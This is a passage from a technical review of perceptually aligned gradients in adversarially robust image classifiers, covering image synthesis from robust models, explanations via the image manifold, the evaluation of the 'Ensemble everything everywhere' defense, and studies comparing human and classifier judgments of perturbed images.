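In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used robust classifiers to generate images. To make a picture of a class, they drew a random starting image from a Gaussian distribution fitted to photographs of that class, then used PGD to raise the class's score. An ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarial training was enough, though its accuracy on ImageNet was only 45%. Similar methods filled in missing parts of photographs and turned horses into zebras. The researchers showed randomly selected results rather than the best-looking ones.

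In one failure case, a classifier trained against L-infinity perturbations only to tell horses from zebras didn't produce meaningful changes, apparently because it relied on the background instead of the animal.

Adversarial training is not the only route to aligned gradients. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied *randomized smoothing*, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of an image:

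$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\eta)\right]$$

Smoothing guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same within some L2 distance of the image. Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network trained on noisy photographs, then attacked it with an L2 budget of 40. The altered images took on features of the target class but were often incoherent. A picture of a solar dish, for example, contained several overlapping dishes. With more smoothing noise, which makes the classifier more robust but less accurate, PGD tended to produce one whole object, while with less noise it scattered parts of the object around the image.

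The same trend appears in *model inversion*, an attack that tries to reconstruct training images from a trained model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports that the gradients used in this attack generally contain more recognizable structure when the model is more robust.

The trend has exceptions. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, compared several ways of training a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The most robust network was trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a separate penalty for any change an attack causes in the output. Its perturbations were less recognizable than those of two slightly less robust networks. When the researchers made the penalty extremely large, the network classified every image as a ship, so no attack could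 change its output, but its perturbations were meaningless.

### Why robust gradients look like objects

Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers often picture this part as a thin curved surface, the *image manifold*. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) proposed in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that adversarial training keeps gradients close to the manifold. They trained a generative model on each of three datasets and used it to find a nearby realistic version of any image. They then used the L2 distance between the two to estimate how far the image was from the manifold. Successful L2 attacks on robust networks produced images closer to the manifold than attacks on standard networks did, and training with a larger perturbation budget brought them closer still.

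Kim and colleagues suggested that a standard network's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, is tilted toward directions in which the data barely vary. After standard training, the earlier linear classifier with one strong and one faint feature has this tilt, so the best L2 attack mostly changes the faint feature and quickly leaves the range of real data. Kim and colleagues tested their idea only on a two-dimensional toy dataset, where adversarial training removed the tilt.

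Helland and VanHoudnos split the training objective into two parts. If the straight-line approximation holds, the loss on the worst perturbed image is

$$L(x) + \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L(x)\rVert_q$$

with $q = 1$ for an L-infinity budget and $q = 2$ for an L2 budget. The $L(x)$ part moves the boundary to separate the classes, and the gradient part makes the loss change slowly around each image. Penalizing the gradient directly, without any attack, gave perturbations with recognizable tires and antlers, though less convincing ones than adversarial training gave. The all-ship network suggests that smoothness on its own is not enough. These were visual judgments about a handful of networks.

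Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju give the most developed explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). They divide any small change to an image into a part along the manifold, which gives another plausible image, and a part at right angles to the manifold. A classifier has *off-manifold robustness* if its output responds much less to the second part than to small changes in general.

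For very small changes, this is the same as having a gradient that lies along the manifold. Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ changes the output by $\nabla f\cdot u$, whose average square is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. Keep only the off-manifold part of the noise, and the average square becomes $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f_{\text{off}}\rVert^2$. The ratio is therefore

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla f_{\text{off}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}$$

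If a gradient has length 4 along the manifold and 3 off it, the ratio is 9/25, or 0.36. When the ratio is zero, the gradient contains only changes that lead to plausible images.

Adversarial training does not distinguish between these directions, so Srinivas and colleagues had to explain why it should favor one. They argue that a classifier needs to respond to some changes along the manifold, because that is where the classes differ. Reducing its response to those changes eventually lowers accuracy, while reducing its response to off-manifold changes does not. They say this is not yet a rigorous proof.

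Their CIFAR-10 experiments fit the argument. As they strengthened robust training, the networks' response to off-manifold noise fell while their response to on-manifold noise stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, both responses and accuracy fell. Gradient alignment peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. Networks trained on small ImageNet pictures showed the same decline. Beyond a certain point, then, a more robust classifier can have less readable gradients.

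Srinivas and colleagues add that the gradient should highlight only what helps to predict the label. To test this, they placed a letter "A" in MNIST images as a distractor, then put noise on either the digit or the letter. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network.

Even robust classifiers have not necessarily learned the shape of the image manifold well. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the set of inputs that a classifier confidently assigns to a class. The overlap was consistent with chance for standard models and only slightly higher for the most robust ones.

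### Readable gradients with little robustness

In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with L-infinity budgets from 1 to 8 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives the networks' accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack.

| Training budget | Unaltered images | Attack budget 4 | Attack budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
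| None (standard) | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

The standard network's gradient looked like a noisy copy of the photograph, while the gradients of all the others followed its content. Attacks with a large budget of 32 turned cats into dogs and trucks into cars even for weakly trained networks. From these pictures alone, a viewer could easily mistake the network in the second row for a robust one, although it classified only 4.5% of images correctly at the usual test budget of 8. It was still more robust than the standard network, which got almost no images right even at a budget of 4. Readable gradients may therefore be a sign of some robust training, but they are a poor guide to how much.

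The networks trained against small perturbations produced nicer pictures and also transferred better to a different dataset. After training on photographs of house numbers, a network with a budget of 1 classified 76.0% of MNIST digits correctly, compared with 54.0% for a standard network and 69.3% for one with a budget of 8. *MAGIC* (2022) later used such a "quasi-robust" classifier for image synthesis because it remains highly accurate.

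A gradient can even change completely while the classifier's answers stay the same. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 demonstration by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Softmax provides a simple way to do this for class scores. Add the same function $g(x)$ to every score, and it cancels out of the probabilities:

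$$\frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k+g}} = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

But the gradient of every score now includes the gradient of $g$, which could look like anything. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so its gradient does not change and is safer to display. Kaur and colleagues used class scores because the results looked better.

### Training for appearance directly

Aligned gradients might still help to make a classifier robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

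$$L(x,y) + \lambda\sum_{c}\left(1-\cos\left(\nabla_x S_c(x),\, g_c(x)\right)\right)$$

Here $g_c(x)$ is a target direction that should make image $x$ look more like class $c$, and the cosine is 1 when the gradient points in exactly that direction. There is no correct target, so they tried four. Three point from the image toward a picture of the class: an arbitrary photograph, the class average, or the most similar photograph in a sample. The fourth comes from a *diffusion model*, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

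The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

| Training | Unaltered images | L2 budget 0.5 | L-infinity budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Aligned to one photograph per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Aligned to the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
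| Aligned to a similar photograph | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Aligned to the diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

Training with the diffusion targets uses no attacks, yet it gave a vision transformer trained from scratch 61.0% robust accuracy, compared with 43.0% for L2 adversarial training at the same L2 budget. Increasing $\lambda$ made the pictures more convincing and the networks more robust. Adding the penalty to TRADES also raised robust accuracy under L-infinity attacks from 43.5% to 45.8%.

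It is less clear whether the *appearance* of the gradients caused this. The penalty fixes the direction of ten gradients at every training image, so nearby images should end up with similar gradients. That smoothness could make a network robust whatever the gradients look like. Pointing every gradient for a class at a single arbitrary photograph produced most of the L2 robustness, which hints at this explanation. Training toward a fixed but meaningless pattern for each class could separate the two effects.

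The result also applies only to networks trained with this penalty. Other classifiers with readable gradients may not be robust, as a prominent defense soon showed.

### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. They called this the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis and built a defense to support it.

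The defense makes copies of each image at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds random noise, shifts and color changes, and gives the stack to one network. Small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers each predict the label. A rule called CrossMax combines their predictions, using a high-ranked score for each class instead of the average so that no single layer can dominate.

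Under AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the best version without adversarial training scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 score was about 5 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier classifier. The attacks also produced impressive pictures, turning a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle and a white cloud into snow on a mountain.

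In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with the official code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset. The table starts with PGD, and each later row except the last adds to the attack in the row above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
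| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the defense's random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this attack and a second, similar one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The defense had masked its gradients. A plot of the loss around an image showed sharp spikes, caused mainly by the random changes to the input, and CrossMax made the attack harder still. As a test, Zhang and colleagues also altered the defense's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial perturbation nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time.

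Averaging over the random choices showed that the loss has a fairly stable overall shape with small spikes on top. These spikes help explain how the pictures could mislead. An attack with a huge budget can follow the overall shape and produce a picture of an apple, while an attack limited to 8 brightness levels gets stuck among the spikes. Success with a large budget therefore didn't show that the small-budget test was working.

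The first version of this evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero, but it had its own serious error. Each round of the attack measured its budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the perturbations could reach 160 brightness levels, 20 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug, and the table uses their corrected figures.

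Fort also reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger form of the defense, and objected to counting every changed answer as a failure. When an attack within the proper budget made the model label a house "road", most of a lecture audience chose "road" too. The objection is fair for the images shown, but there were only two, and the audience chose from a short list. Some of the perturbations that Zhang and colleagues found with their corrected attack were readable, such as a cat turning into a dog, but others did not seem to be.

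Zhang and colleagues could not attack the version behind Fort and Lakshminarayanan's 72%, because it combined three trained models that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released. Even so, robust accuracy above 20% is far from the original 48%.

One of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's comparisons now counts against their hypothesis. They generated images from a plain gray start with their model and with the best adversarially trained CIFAR-100 classifier, which had a robust accuracy of 42.7%. Their model's images looked like real objects, while the other classifier produced "suggestive patterns, but not real images". If their model's robust accuracy is really between 14% and about 20%, the other classifier was at least twice as robust, even though its images were less recognizable. Zhang and colleagues cite ME-Net as a precedent, an earlier defense that also had interpretable perturbations and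 low robustness.

### How the attack can supply the meaning

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also showed that changing only the attack can produce readable images from ordinary classifiers. They optimized a sum of perturbations at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, each enlarged to full size, instead of a single perturbation at full resolution.

For example, if four pixels in a block have gradients (1, 1, 1, 1), a coarse pixel covering the block has a gradient of 4. A gradient step of size $\alpha$ at both resolutions then changes each pixel by $5\alpha$. If the gradients are (1, −1, 1, −1), they cancel in the coarse pixel, and each pixel changes by only $\alpha$. So the attack favors broad shapes over grain, although it could still produce any pattern.

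The researchers tried this on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, with a caption asking for a photo of the University of Cambridge. They kept CLIP's weights the same and varied the attack. An ordinary attack produced noise. Adding random pixel noise during the attack produced a hint of structure, small random shifts produced the shapes of buildings, and using all the resolutions produced a fully readable picture.

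The same effect may explain some of the defense's readable perturbations. The defense's gradient passes back through the shrunken copies of the image, which adds broad, smooth changes whether or not the network is robust.

### Measuring appearance

Ganz and colleagues judged alignment by eye because, they said, no quantitative measure existed. Many different changes could make a cat look more like a dog, so there is no single correct gradient to compare with. Researchers now use several numerical substitutes.

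- **Human ratings.** People name the class they see or rate how realistic a change is, as in the studies by Menn's and Boreiko's groups. This comes closest to the definition, but the answers depend on the choices offered and on how the researchers display the perturbation.
- **Scores for generated images.** The Inception Score rises when a standard network classifies the images confidently and they cover many classes. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares their statistics with those of real photographs, and lower is better.
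- **Distance to a generative model's output.** Kim and colleagues used this to estimate how far an altered image is from the image manifold.
- **Agreement with a generative model's gradient.** Srinivas and colleagues compared a classifier's gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more probable. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of $x$, that direction is $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$. They measured the similarity with LPIPS, a *perceptual distance* that compares how another neural network responds to two images.

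Attacks can distort these measures too. The ImageNet images that Santurkar and colleagues generated had a better Inception Score than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time (259 against 233), but a much worse FID (36.0 against 7.4). They explained that their images are adversarial perturbations, which often transfer to other networks, so the network that computes the Inception Score may be more confident than it should be. Agreement with a diffusion model would also be a poor test of a classifier that Ganz and colleagues had trained to copy such a model.

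Pixel artifacts can also have little effect on measures that cover the whole image. Suppose the closest version of an image that a generative model can produce is at an L2 distance of 5 from it. Ten stray pixel values, each off by 0.3, could be obvious to a viewer, but they would raise the distance only to about 5.09 if they do not overlap with the existing error.

The choice of pictures matters at least as much. Fort and Lakshminarayanan allowed changes of up to 128 brightness levels in their examples, 16 times the budget in their robustness tests. Aggarwal and colleagues' large attacks used 32 times the training budget of their weakest robust network. Kaur and colleagues' pictures used an L2 budget of 40, enough to change every color value in a 224 by 224 photograph by about 26 brightness levels. Such pictures show the result of following the gradient over a long distance, and a perturbation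 within the test budget may look quite different.

Captions also help viewers recognize perturbations. Helland and VanHoudnos could identify some of the standard network's perturbations, but only once they knew the target class. A fair display would use randomly chosen images, the same budget as the robustness test, and no labels. It would also report how many attacks failed, since discarding failures can change which perturbations people see.

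### Testing whether an artifact matters

A visible speck shows that the attack changed those pixels, but the change may not have affected the classifier's answer. Random starts and sign steps can also leave specks.

To find out, one can remove the artifact and run the classifier again. Let $x$ be the original image, $\delta$ the perturbation, and $m$ a mask that is 1 on the artifact and 0 elsewhere. Let $M$ be the score of the attacker's class minus the score of the correct class, so that the attack has succeeded when $M$ is positive. The effect of the artifact is

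$$M(x+\delta) - M\left(x+(1-m)\odot\delta\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. This restores the marked pixels to their original values and leaves the rest of the perturbation in place. The edited image is still within the budget, because removing part of a perturbation never makes it larger.

Suppose $M$ is −4 for the original image and 2 after the attack. If removing the specks lowers $M$ only to 1.8, they contributed almost nothing. If it lowers $M$ to −1, the attack depended on them. Removing any part of a perturbation tends to weaken it, so a second run should remove an equally large part elsewhere for comparison. The person who draws the mask should not know the scores.

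The test can miss artifacts that duplicate one another. If either of two specks is enough to change the label, removing just one leaves the label unchanged. Removing both together helps, as does adding the artifact alone to the original image, which measures $M(x+m\odot\delta)-M(x)$.

The Pointwise Attack on MNIST includes a version of this test, so every speck it leaves affects the classifier's answer. That does not show whether the stray pixels left by PGD also affect it.

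Kim and colleagues ran a related test on CIFAR-10. They used each network's gradients to rank the pixels of every image, replaced between 10% and 90% of the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value, and trained new networks on the modified images. The more this reduced accuracy compared with removing random pixels, the better the ranking had identified useful information. They also removed the lowest-ranked pixels, which should reduce accuracy only slightly if the ranking is good. Rankings from networks trained against stronger attacks generally did better, with one exception among the L2-trained networks. This is better evidence than a sharp picture that the gradients of robust networks identify useful pixels. But the test removes parts of photographs, not parts of perturbations, and because it involves retraining, it measures what a new network can learn rather than what changed the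 attacked network's prediction.

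## Do people and robust classifiers agree about altered images?

Researchers can test whether a perturbation is meaningful by showing the altered image to people and comparing their answers with a classifier's. These experiments have found both strong agreement and strong disagreement. The result depends largely on whether the researchers looked for images that change one classifier's answer or images that two classifiers label differently.

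### Perturbations that change people's answers

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) provide the best evidence for agreement in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used PGD to alter 224-by-224-pixel photographs, guided by a standard ResNet50 or one of three robust versions, trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. People recruited online saw each altered photograph for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab.

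The main results are for perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 30, ten times the limit used to train the most effective network. A perturbation of norm 30 could change every color value by about 20 brightness levels out of 255. This is small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130.

Perturbations of this size, made using the network trained at a budget of 3, changed about 90% of people's answers away from the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, versus 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations made using the network trained at 10 also changed people's answers, but had to be larger to have the same effect. Those made using the network trained at 1 were much less effective. Results were largely the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

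Several comparisons suggest that the effect on people depended on the content of the perturbations, not just their size. Gaziv and colleagues estimated that people's answers are stable under random noise with a norm of up to 30. Perturbations of that size from the standard network had almost no effect on people. The researchers also blended each photograph with a real photograph of the target category. A change with a norm of 30 covers only about a quarter of the distance between two typical photographs, and these blends did not make people choose the target more often.

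People's answers were still harder to change than networks' answers. Nobody can compute an attack on a person's brain, so the fair comparison is with a second network of the same kind that was not used to compute the attack. Changing people's answers at the same rate as that network's took a perturbation about twice as large.

An earlier experiment found a weaker effect using classifiers that were not adversarially trained. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten such ImageNet networks at once, with an L-infinity budget of 32 brightness levels. They showed the altered images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then showed a rapid series of random patterns to cut short further visual processing. Each person chose between two categories, such as cat and dog.

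People made more mistakes on the altered images than on the originals. To check whether the perturbations had just made the pictures harder to see, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it. Flipping keeps the perturbation's contrast and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the unflipped perturbation than with the flipped one.

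In another test, people had to choose between two wrong categories, such as "cat" and "dog" for an airplane perturbed toward "dog". They chose the targeted category more than half the time for all three pairs of categories, which poor image quality cannot explain. But with longer viewing, the true category remained obvious in most cases.

The number of networks attacked may help explain why images altered using ten standard networks could influence people when those altered using Gaziv's single standard network could not. An attack on many networks favors changes that work on all of them, much as averaging did in the experiments by Menn and colleagues. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that a cat altered to be classified as a dog looked more like a dog as they attacked more networks. Their study and Gaziv's also differed in perturbation budget and viewing time, so the number of networks may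 not explain the whole difference.

### Images that divide two classifiers

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, looked for images on which two classifiers confidently disagree. Suppose classifier $A$ should find a 7 in an image and classifier $B$ a 3. The method starts from random noise and changes the image to raise the score

$$\min\{p_A(7),\; 1-p_A(3),\; p_B(3),\; 1-p_B(7)\}$$

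where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that $A$ gives to the presence of a 7. The score is high only if both classifiers are confident and contradict each other, so at least one of them must disagree with a human viewer. There is no original photograph, which means that anything recognizable in the result must come from the classifiers.

Thirty people rated the digit images and 60 rated images made for CIFAR-10 classifiers. They gave each class a probability from 0% to 100%. The table shows the average correlation between these ratings and each classifier's probabilities.

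| Classifier | Images that divide classifiers | Ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four standard networks | 0.434 to 0.498 | 0.918 to 0.921 |
| MNIST, robust to L-infinity | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| MNIST, robust to L2 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| MNIST, analysis by synthesis | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| CIFAR-10, three standard networks | 0.162 to 0.208 | 0.795 to 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10, robust to L-infinity | 0.340 | 0.696 |
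| CIFAR-10, robust to L2 | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| CIFAR-10, hybrid generative model | 0.351 | 0.827 |

On digits, the network trained against L-infinity changes was no closer to people's judgments than the standard networks, which fits with its reliance on single bright pixels. The network trained against L2 changes was closer, and its images contained traces of readable digits. On CIFAR-10, both robust networks were clearly closer to people's judgments than the standard networks on the disputed images. On ordinary photographs, they were further from people's judgments than the standard networks and made more mistakes.

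Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, write that people in the earlier study tended to agree with a robust classifier when it was paired with a standard one. When both classifiers were robust, people often could not recognize anything in the image.

How much we can learn about a classifier from an unrecognizable image is debatable, because a network trained only to tell ten digits apart isn't trained to report that an image contains no digit. Golan and colleagues anticipated this objection and trained one of their standard networks mostly on images without digits, including letters and scrambled digits. It still identified digits in images that people found meaningless. They did not run this test on a robust network.

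### Different images, same activity in the network

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied large changes to an image that barely affect a network's response, which are the reverse of adversarial perturbations. They adjusted noise until the activity it produced in one layer closely matched the activity produced by a photograph. All later layers then match too, so the network gives both images the same label. They call the resulting image a *model metamer*.

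People saw each metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and picked one of 16 categories. For standard networks, metamers made from the last layers looked like noise, and people did little better than guessing. Adversarial training made metamers much easier to recognize, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not help. Forcing a standard network's metamers to be smooth helped somewhat, but less than adversarial training, so adversarial training does more than suppress fine grain. People still recognized late-layer metamers from every robust network less often than they recognized photographs.

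More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognizable metamers. Across 26 standard and robust vision networks, the rank correlation between robustness and metamer recognizability was 0.73, but most of that correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

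One modified version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, reduces aliasing by blurring its data before shrinking it. Another starts with fixed filters modeled on the visual cortex and adds noise during training. The two were about equally robust, but people recognized the metamers of the low-aliasing network far more often, mainly those from its middle layers. The way a network downsamples can therefore affect how well it matches human vision even when it doesn't affect measured robustness.

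Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. When people could not recognize a metamer, the other networks usually couldn't either. Much of the mismatch therefore came from quirks of individual networks rather than a general difference between networks and people. Other networks recognized metamers from robust networks more often, which suggests that adversarial training removes some of these quirks.

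### Disagreement without pixel artifacts

Reznik and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet photographs, rather than noise images or pixel-by-pixel changes. They assigned a different category to each of two robust classifiers and searched for BigGAN inputs whose images the classifiers would label with those categories. The search adjusted 130 numbers, of which 128 vary the picture and two set the mixture of the two categories. At each step it tried 22 candidates and moved toward those that both classifiers most confidently labeled with their assigned categories. It used no gradients, so gradient masking could not interfere with it.

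The four classifiers were two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), all trained with an L-infinity budget of 4 out of 255. The researchers used eight categories, including lion, race car and container ship. They kept the three most divisive images for every combination of classifiers and categories, 1,008 in all. Sixty participants then each chose between the two categories for 168 images, with no time limit, so ten people judged each image.

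| Who predicts a participant's answer | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to divide it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | The same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Made to divide two of the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 67.3% on average |
| One other participant | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

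Even on images that all ten participants labeled the same way, the four targeted classifiers agreed with them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, so ambiguity alone does not explain the disagreement. Agreement was no better when participants said they were certain of their answers. When the researchers took the strength of each classifier's preference into account, the two convolutional networks showed a weak match with people.

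The figures near 50% show that none of the four classifiers stood out as closer to people. The average over all four must be about 50%, however good or bad they are, because two classifiers give different answers for each image and the participant's choice always matches exactly one of them. A single classifier could still have scored much higher at the expense of the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated the human answers from one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

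The 17 further classifiers, which played no part in making the images, are a better guide to the size of the mismatch. They agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. A short calculation can separate their differences with each other from their shared differences with people. For one image, let $p$ be the share of classifiers that choose the first category and $q$ the share of people who do. A randomly chosen classifier and a randomly chosen person agree with probability

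$$\tfrac12 + 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right)$$

The same formula gives the agreement between two classifiers if $q$ is replaced by $p$, and between two people if $p$ is replaced by $q$. Given the agreement within each group, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average agreement between the groups to

$$0.5 + \sqrt{(0.672-0.5)(0.813-0.5)} \approx 0.732$$

So even if the classifiers as a group leaned the same way as people on every image, they would agree with individual people at most 73.2% of the time. On this estimate, about 8 points of the 14-point gap between 81.3% and 67.3% come from the classifiers' disagreements with one another. The other 6 come from leanings that the classifiers share with one another but not with people.

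The mismatch doesn't depend on pixel artifacts. The search could not set individual pixels, and the researchers enlarged the generator's 128-by-128 pictures before running the classifiers on them. A generator can add odd textures, but every image contained an object-like form. So removing the specks and grain from a robust classifier's perturbations would not guarantee that it sorts images as people do.

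It would be fairer to compare a targeted classifier with a targeted person, but no one can run that experiment. The closest study, *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, reports attacks on the activity of neurons in the visual system of monkeys. These neurons were about as susceptible as the artificial neurons in robust networks. People may likewise have individual weaknesses that these experiments could not find.

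### Why both results can hold

A perturbation can contain enough meaningful change to persuade people, along with patterns that affect only the classifier. Let $s$ be the strength of doglike features that everyone responds to, such as a snout. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be patterns to which only classifier 1 or only classifier 2 responds. In a very simple model, the scores for "dog" are:

- $s$ for a person
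- $s + g_1$ for classifier 1
- $s + g_2$ for classifier 2

An L2 attack on classifier 1 with a budget of 3 works best when it raises $s$ and $g_1$ equally, by about 2.1 each. The classifier's score then rises by 4.2 and the person's by 2.1, so both may now answer "dog". This resembles the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, and perceptually aligned gradients would have the same effect.

Now look for an image that classifier 1 calls a dog and classifier 2 does not. The search raises the difference between their scores:

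$$(s+g_1)-(s+g_2) = g_1-g_2$$

The doglike features $s$ cancel in the difference between the two classifiers, so the best change raises $g_1$ by 2.1, lowers $g_2$ by 2.1 and leaves $s$ unchanged. The person therefore sees no reason to side with either classifier. If classifier 2 is instead a standard network that hardly responds to $s$, the difference is $s+g_1-g_2$. The doglike features remain in it, so the person sides with the robust classifier. Golan's CIFAR-10 images broadly fit this pattern.

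The patterns $g_1$ and $g_2$ could be specks, a background color, or too much weight on one part of an object. BigGAN's images nearly always resemble something, so people can still agree on what they see while each classifier relies on its own cues.

The model leaves out patterns that several classifiers share. Without such patterns, changing a second network's answer should take at least as large a perturbation as changing a person's, but people needed about twice as large a perturbation as the second network. Networks with the same training may share cues that people do not use, or people may need stronger evidence before they change their answer.

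The training objective does little to correct such differences because it applies only near the training photographs. An L-infinity change of 4 brightness levels in every color value has an L2 norm of about 6 at this image size, while two typical photographs are about 130 apart. In between, the objective doesn't specify where one category should end and another begin. Gaziv's perturbations succeeded at ten times the maximum size used in training, so some useful behavior carries over into this region, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between robust accuracy and agreement with people among their 17 further classifiers.

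### Answer choices, image selection and norms

Forced choices can make agreement look stronger than it is. When Gaziv and colleagues started from pure noise, people chose the target category 70% of the time, more often than when the starting images were photographs, even though the images for some categories were often unconvincing. People had to choose one of nine categories and couldn't answer "none of these", so a faint resemblance may have been enough. The CIFAR-10 raters in Golan's study could reject every category, but they were told that each image contained a hint of at least one. In Reznik's study, a participant who saw neither a lion nor a race car still had to pick one.

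Agreement also doesn't mean that people were fooled. If a perturbation adds a convincing snout to a cat, "dog" may be a reasonable answer for both a person and a classifier. Elsayed and colleagues raised this problem about their own clearest example, an altered image of a cat that looked like a dog even to people with unlimited time to view it. They pointed out that it is hard to define the true category of an image that was not taken by a camera.

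Brief viewing is a serious limitation of Elsayed's results but explains less of the conflict between the later studies. Gaziv's effects persisted when people saw the images for 800 milliseconds, and Feather's participants had trouble recognizing metamers shown for only 300 milliseconds. But nobody in Gaziv's study had unlimited time, so careful inspection might still have reduced the effect.

Selection matters more for Reznik's figures because the researchers kept the images that divided robust classifiers most strongly. The 67.3% is therefore not an estimate of agreement on everyday photographs. The results show that a considerable gap remained between these networks and people after adversarial training, but not whether the training had narrowed it, because the researchers tested no standard classifiers.

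The training norm may account for part of the conflict. Reznik's four main classifiers were all trained against L-infinity changes, while Gaziv's best results came from L2 training. Gaziv found that networks trained against L-infinity changes were significantly worse at steering people toward a chosen category. In Golan's study, the L2 network was also closer to people on digits, though the two norms gave nearly equal results on CIFAR-10. Repeating the BigGAN search with L2-trained networks, and using Reznik's four classifiers to guide Gaziv's perturbations, would show how much of the conflict comes from the norm.

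## Do the artifacts shrink as robust training is scaled up?

Larger robust classifiers, trained on more images, might lose the artifacts that smaller ones keep. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about a broader version of this question in 2018, in an exchange Davis quotes in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent would leave "weird squiggles" in the functions it learns, where typical-looking inputs get an answer the designers never intended. He wrote that nobody can "iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power", at least not with any amount the universe could supply.

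Christiano replied that a network probably needs more capacity, and hence more data, to classify every perturbed image correctly than to classify most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably succeed with enough of both.
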